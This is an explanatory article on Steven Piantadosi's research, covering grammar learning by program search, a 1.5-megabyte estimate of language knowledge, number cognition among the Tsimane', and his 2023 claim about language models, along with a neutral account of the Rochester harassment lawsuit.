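In *Thank Your Intelligent Mother for Your Big Brain*, the anthropologist Holly Dunsworth (2016) points out that people in traditional societies wean their children at two and a half to three years, which is early for an ape of our size. Humans, the most intelligent primates, therefore don't fit the pattern that is meant to explain their intelligence. Weaning age may be a poor measure for humans, whose children depend on adults for years afterwards. But the model also leaves out those years. In its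 growth curve, the head is almost fully grown about 20 months after conception, so childhood lasts less than a year after a nine-month pregnancy. Dunsworth concludes that the link between the theory and the evidence rests largely on an untested assumption, that intelligence matters especially for human parents.

Scientists also disagree about whether human babies are born early. Dunsworth notes that human pregnancy is long for a primate of our size, and that birth may come when the mother can no longer meet the fetus's growing energy needs. But human newborns have an unusually small share of their adult brain size, and by that measure they are born seven months early compared with other great apes, according to *Cooperative Breeding as a Likely Early Catalyst of Human Evolution*. The energy explanation is compatible with the model, which requires only some limit on size at birth. A more difficult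 objection comes from Dean Falk, another anthropologist, who told Scientific American that walking upright made infants helpless millions of years before brains began to grow. If so, large brains cannot be what first made babies helpless, although the loop could still have taken over later.

The theory offers a reason why insects, reptiles and fish did not become as intelligent as humans despite having had far longer to do so, a question many other theories leave open. In egg-laying species, the skull can form after the egg has left the mother, so brain size does not limit how mature the young are when they hatch. Only live birth links brain size to maturity at birth. Crows and parrots, which are intelligent and depend on their parents for a long time, fit the idea that caring for young favours intelligence even without the loop.

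### The lawsuit and the move to Berkeley

In December 2017, Piantadosi, Kidd, Aslin and other current and former Rochester faculty and students sued the university over its handling of sexual harassment complaints about a colleague in their department. The faculty members also alleged that university officials had retaliated against them for complaining, Scientific American reported in *9 Researchers Sue University of Rochester over Sexual-Harassment Allegations*. A university spokesperson said the university was deeply committed to a safe and respectful campus.

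The plaintiffs said they had been excluded from departmental meetings, given burdensome workloads and shunned by colleagues, according to the Associated Press' *U of Rochester, ex-professors settle retaliation claims*. The colleague was not a defendant. Investigations commissioned by the university found that his behaviour was unprofessional but had not broken the law or any policy in force at the time. His lawyer said he believed a court would have reached the same conclusion.

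Piantadosi and Kidd, who are married, resigned in 2018 to protest the university's handling of the allegations and moved to the University of California, Berkeley. Charuchandra reported in *Two University of Rochester Professors Resign in Protest* that the colleague's lawyers called the couple's resignation letter misleading and said the couple's actions had damaged his personal and professional life.

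In March 2020 a federal judge dismissed the claims against the university's president and provost, according to Inside Higher Ed. The same month, the university and the plaintiffs settled for $9.4 million, with no admission of fault. The university said it settled partly because its insurer was willing to pay the whole amount. In a joint statement, printed in full in WXXI News' *University of Rochester and harassment plaintiffs reach $9.4 million settlement in lawsuit*, the university thanked Piantadosi and the others by name for raising their concerns and said their efforts had led to real improvements in its procedures. The plaintiffs expressed confidence in its leaders. The judge dismissed the rest of the case that May because of the settlement, so the claims against the university never went to trial.

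## What has his laboratory at Berkeley found?

The computation and language lab focuses on how people acquire language and on their systems of concepts, according to Guan and colleagues. Piantadosi also belongs to Berkeley's Helen Wills Neuroscience Institute. With Yuan Yang of the Georgia Institute of Technology, he extended the program-building approach of his thesis from counting to grammar.

### Can a general learner acquire grammar from examples?

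Linguists who believe that grammar is partly innate have often relied on a theorem that E. Mark Gold proved in 1967. Gold showed that a learner who hears only correct sentences cannot always identify the language, even when the possible languages are simple. In slides from February 2023, Piantadosi notes that researchers have cited the theorem once every four days on average since 1967.

Suppose a language's only word is "a", so every sentence is a string of a's. The language may or may not have a maximum sentence length. A learner who assumes that the longest sentence heard so far is the longest allowed will never arrive at the unlimited language. If the learner instead decides at some point that there is no limit, no sentence they hear will prove this wrong, even if there is one. Many people concluded from this problem that children must have innate restrictions on what a grammar can be.

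In *One model for the learning of language* (2022), Yang and Piantadosi point out that Gold's proof covers the worst case, in which a parent may choose sentences to mislead the child. If sentences come up with stable probabilities, a learner can also draw conclusions from what never comes up. Suppose sentences in the unlimited language have a one-in-three chance of ending after each word, so that about 30% of them have more than three words. If the learner hears 20 sentences and none has more than three words, the odds shift by a factor of about 1,100 towards a language with the same proportions but a three-word maximum.

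Other researchers had already proved that learning from examples can work in principle. Yang and Piantadosi built a learner that does it. The learner receives strings of letters and searches for a program that would produce them. The programs are built from operations that are not specific to language. They can join strings, remove the first letter, insert one string into the middle of another, compare strings, make random choices, use "if", "and", "or" and "not", and call themselves or each other.

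As in the number model, a program scores well if it is short and makes the observed strings probable. If the strings are *ab*, *aab* and *aaab*, a program that produces only *a*, *aa* and *aaa* gets every string wrong, and a strict score would be zero. To give such programs partial credit, Yang and Piantadosi assumed some noise that can delete letters from the end of a string and add new ones. The program then scores above zero, and the search can improve it. The search makes random changes to its current program and tends to keep the ones that raise the score. It ran for between a minute and seven days per language.

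They tested the learner mainly on formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by an exact rule. One famous example contains *ab*, *aabb*, *aaabbb* and so on, always with as many b's as a's. Chomsky compared this pattern to English sentences in which every "if" needs a "then". A device with a fixed amount of memory cannot produce exactly this set, because there is no limit to the number of a's it may have to match. From examples alone, the learner found this program:

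1. Write *a*.
2. With probability 1/3, add nothing. Otherwise, run the whole program again and add the result.
3. Write *b*.

The program produces *ab* 1/3 of the time, *aabb* 2/9 and *aaabbb* 4/27, which matches the frequencies in the data. It also builds each string from the inside out, as a grammar would, so *aabb* has the structure [*a* [*a b*] *b*].

A harder language adds an equal number of c's, as in *aabbcc*. No context-free grammar, the kind that textbooks use to describe phrases inside phrases, can produce it. The learner found a program that adds an *a* to the front and a *c* to the end on each run. The program also passes a growing string of b's from one run to the next, and puts it in the middle when it stops. The learner got nearly everything right after about ten examples, whereas one that only memorised strings would have needed about 100,000.

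Yang and Piantadosi tested their learner on 56 simple formal languages. In most cases the best program it found was correct or very close, often after fewer than ten strings. They checked this by comparing the 25 most probable strings with those in the data. The learner did poorly on the language of all strings that have equal numbers of a's, b's and c's in any order, because that rule has no short expression in its primitives. In a separate set of tests, it could only approximate the pattern of English auxiliary verbs.

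They also tried a small English-like grammar with adjectives, prepositional phrases and sentences inside sentences. The learner came close to this grammar after a few hundred strings. At 200 strings, some of the leading programs still accepted rare sentences that others ruled out.

These results are strong evidence against the claim that no general-purpose learner could acquire unlimited rule systems from examples. The learner acquired "any number of a's" more easily than the finite list *a*, *aa*, *aaa*, because the unlimited rule has a shorter program. Some critics had argued that a learner like this has more built in than an innate grammar would, since it starts with infinitely many hypotheses. Yang and Piantadosi answer with Jorge Luis Borges's story about a library that contains every possible book. Three words ("all possible books") are enough to specify the whole library, but specifying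 one typical book takes a great many. Their reply works as long as the primitives are few and simple, which they are here.

Whether children learn this way is much less clear. The learner saw only correct strings. In the English-like test it saw labels such as "noun" and "verb" instead of words, so someone else had already sorted the vocabulary. Children hear interrupted sentences made from thousands of words, and have to work out the categories themselves. But children can also see what people are talking about, while the learner has no access to meaning. Yang and Piantadosi acknowledge that they don't know how to extend the model to a realistic vocabulary. They also leave open whether it could learn subtler facts, such as why English speakers reject "What did you meet the man who wrote?" Many linguists now base the case for innate grammar on facts like that.

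Two groups of linguists objected in letters to the journal. Elliot Murphy and Evelina Leivada wrote that the model learns "strings, not structures". Piantadosi and Yang (2022) answered in *Reply to Murphy and Leivada* that the model could not generalise as it does without inferring structure. They are right about programs like the one above, but the test checks only the strings. A program could pass while grouping the words differently from a human speaker, and the grouping often determines what a sentence means.

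Jordan Kodner and colleagues wrote that the model turns its hypotheses into context-free grammars. In *Reply to Kodner et al*, Piantadosi and Yang (2022) correctly responded that it never does, and that such a model could not have learned languages that those grammars cannot generate. The misunderstanding may come from the prior, which uses a context-free grammar, but only to score each program's complexity.

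### Can the search be faster?

A search that takes days is a problem for explaining how children think, although Yang and Piantadosi don't claim that people search the same way. In *The Child as Hacker* (2020), Joshua Rule, Tenenbaum and Piantadosi had suggested that children work more like programmers, who rarely change code at random. They have many techniques for revising it, and they try to make it faster, simpler or easier to re-use as well as more accurate.

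In *Symbolic metaprogram search improves learning efficiency and explains rule learning in humans* (2024), Rule, Piantadosi and colleagues built a model with a few such techniques. One lines up similar cases and replaces whatever differs with a variable. They gave the model and 389 people 100 rules to work out from examples, such as "repeat every number in the list twice". People predicted the right list 52% of the time on average. With 500,000 search steps per example, both the new model and the software behind the 2022 language learner performed about as well as people. With 5,000 steps, the older software did far worse, while the new model kept at least 84% of its learning rate. But most of the problems Rule and colleagues chose suited the new model's techniques. The model also never learned to add up a list or reverse it, which people usually managed.

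The 2023 slides list algorithm learning among indigenous Amazonians as one of the lab's continuing projects. *Children use algorithm induction to discover patterns in data*, a paper from May 2026, studies such learning in children of the Tsimane', an indigenous people of the Bolivian Amazon.

### How much does a speaker have to learn?

The language learner shows that a few examples can be enough to find a rule. Mollica and Piantadosi (2019), in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, asked how much there is to learn in total. They used rough estimates of the kind the physicist Enrico Fermi was known for, and defined the information learned as the drop in entropy, or uncertainty:

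information learned = H(before learning) − H(after learning)

Their estimates for an adult English speaker, in bits, are:

| What the speaker knows | Lower bound | Best guess | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech sounds | 375 | 750 | 1,500 |
| Word forms | 200,000 | 400,000 | 640,000 |
| Word meanings | 553,809 | 12,000,000 | 40,000,000 |
| Word frequencies | 40,000 | 80,000 | 120,000 |
| Syntax | 134 | 697 | 1,394 |
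| Total | 794,318 | 12,481,447 | 40,762,894 |

The best guess comes to about 1.5 megabytes, or 1,900 bits a day for 18 years.

Mollica and Piantadosi assumed 50 speech sounds at 15 bits each, based on how precisely listeners perceive cues such as the short delay that distinguishes "p" from "b". They also assumed that an adult knows 40,000 words and idioms. The sounds of an average word carry 43 bits if each sound is unpredictable, but only 16 if the three sounds before it help to predict it. They guessed that more context would reduce this to 10. To estimate how much people know about word frequency, they asked 251 people which of two words was more common. People were right 77% of the time, which the researchers took to mean that people sort words into about four levels of frequency, at 2 bits per word.

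Meanings are much harder to measure because there is no accepted theory of what a meaning is. Mollica and Piantadosi treated each meaning as a small region in a many-dimensional space. Learning "accordion" narrows the possibilities from the whole space to one region. Distances between nouns in a large database suggested about 1 bit per dimension, and earlier research suggested about 300 dimensions, so they estimated about 300 bits per word.

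For the lower bound, they assumed, as Fodor argued, that people are born with all their concepts. A child would then only have to match 40,000 words to 40,000 concepts, but even that takes more than half a million bits of information.

For syntax, they counted the ways of grouping the words in a sentence. Three words have two possible groupings, as in "Bill [met John]" and "[Jill's sister] cried", so knowing the right one takes 1 bit. Eleven words have 16,796 possible groupings, which takes about 14 bits. They added up the bits for 111 textbook sentences that cover a wide range of constructions.

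Meanings make up 96% of the total and are the least certain part. The formula for meanings seems to contain a mistake, since it uses the standard deviation where the usual formula for entropy uses the variance. Correcting it would double the best guess for meanings to 24 million bits, or 3 megabytes. The figure for syntax is probably too low because it covers only grouping and not, for example, knowing that "what" is the object of "buy" in "What did you buy?" But it would have to be about 17,000 times too low to rival the best guess for meanings. The ranking of meanings above syntax is therefore much more certain than the 1.5 megabytes in the title.

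Mollica and Piantadosi conclude that the long argument over innate syntax concerns less information than the meanings of a few words. They argue that if people have any innate knowledge specific to language, it most likely helps with meanings. This doesn't follow from the number of bits alone, because a small amount of information can still be hard to find, and 697 bits is enough to pick out one grammar from about 10²¹⁰. Some nativists also think children only set a few dozen yes-or-no switches in an innate grammar, so they would expect syntax to need few bits.

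The estimate treats speakers as if they all end up with the same meanings. Marti, Wu and colleagues, including Kidd and Piantadosi, tested this assumption in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (2023). They asked 1,799 Americans questions such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. People gave the same answer 88% of the time when a question was repeated, but two people chosen at random agreed only half the time. A statistical model sorted the answers into 5 to 13 versions of each animal concept and 9 to 19 versions of each politician concept. People typically expected about two-thirds of others to agree with them, even when almost nobody did. A second experiment, in which people judged whether each animal or politician had features such as "smart", found similar numbers of versions. The high consistency rules out random answering, but some of the variety may come from how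 people interpreted the question. One person may compare animals by where they live and another by ancestry, even if both know the same things about finches.

### Do people need number words to think about exact numbers?

The Tsimane' number about 13,000 and live by farming and foraging. Their language has number words up to 100, but many adults can't count that far. According to MIT News' *Study suggests words are needed to think about numbers*, Piantadosi, Gibson and Julian Jara-Ettinger found in 2014 that Tsimane' children learn number words in the same stages as children in industrialised societies, but several years later, starting at about five and finishing at about eight. This supports the order of stages in Piantadosi's thesis model, in which a learner who hears fewer number words takes longer to work out counting.

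*Exact Number Concepts Are Limited to the Verbal Count Range* (Pitt, Gibson and Piantadosi, 2022) tested whether adults need number words to keep track of exact quantities above four. Earlier evidence came largely from the Pirahã of Brazil, whose language has no exact number words. But the Pirahã also don't use money or units of measurement, so their difficulty with exact numbers could have other causes. The researchers could compare Tsimane' adults who share a culture but differ in how high they can count.

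The researchers recruited 15 people who could count to somewhere between 6 and 20, and 15 who could count past 40. The experimenter laid out a row of objects, and the participant had to lay out the same number. In the easier version, participants laid their row alongside the first, so they could pair the objects one by one. In the harder version, they laid it at a right angle, which made pairing difficult. The researchers added objects after a correct answer and removed some after a mistake. They stopped after 20 trials or three failures in a row at the same number.

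In the harder version, the low counters began to lose track between 7 and 11 objects, and the high counters after 28, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Counting Ability May Emerge From the “Cognitive Technology” of Number Words*. Pitt and colleagues also estimated where each person switched from exact matching to approximation, which was at or below the highest number the person could count to. Someone who could count to 10 typically began making mistakes at 8 or 9, and someone who could count to 15 at 13 or 14.

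Pitt and colleagues call this unambiguous evidence that language makes large exact numbers possible. That claim is too strong, because the study compared 30 people whom nobody had assigned to learn more or fewer number words. People who count higher may also have had more schooling, or more practice at tasks where the exact number matters. In the easier version, which requires no counting, the high counters made no mistakes, but the low counters were right only 70% of the time with more than five objects. Number words alone can't explain that difference, which suggests that schooling or practice may also have played a part. However, general practice doesn't easily explain why people's mistakes began so close to the end of their own counting range.

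The symbols also don't have to be words. Gibson told MIT News that fingers might work, and the science writer Emma Young gives the example of an abacus. *Verbal counting and the timing of number acquisition*, a 2022 paper that Piantadosi co-wrote, describes Australian children whose languages have no words for large exact numbers. They did as well on exact number tasks as English-speaking children in Melbourne, often by using the spatial arrangement of the objects. In five studies with American children aged three to five, success at exact matching was associated with understanding how counting works, not just with knowing a few number words, though even children who understood counting sometimes failed.

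In *Numerical cognition in speakers of an Amazonian language*, da Silva Sinha, Sabino and colleagues (2026) tested 12 speakers of Awetý, a Brazilian language with exactly 20 number words. The Awetý speakers did as well as Portuguese speakers on tasks with up to 20 objects. Pitt and colleagues would predict this, but a real test of their view would need sets larger than 20. Overall, the evidence suggests that most people rely on a counting system, usually but not always spoken words, to keep track of large exact numbers.

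### The 2023 argument about language models

In *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language* (2023), Piantadosi argued that large language models acquire grammar from text without innate grammatical rules, and that linguists should take them seriously as theories of language. The paper extends his and Yang's earlier argument against claims that grammar is unlearnable, using neural networks instead of a search over short programs.

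Kodner, Sarah Payne and Jeffrey Heinz replied the same year in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*. Their main objection was that children learn a language from several orders of magnitude less data than these models need, so the models don't explain how children do it. They added that a scientific theory has to provide explanations people can understand, as well as accurate predictions. The objection about data does not apply to the 2022 learner, which needed only a few hundred strings to learn its English-like grammar, but that learner was not given real English.
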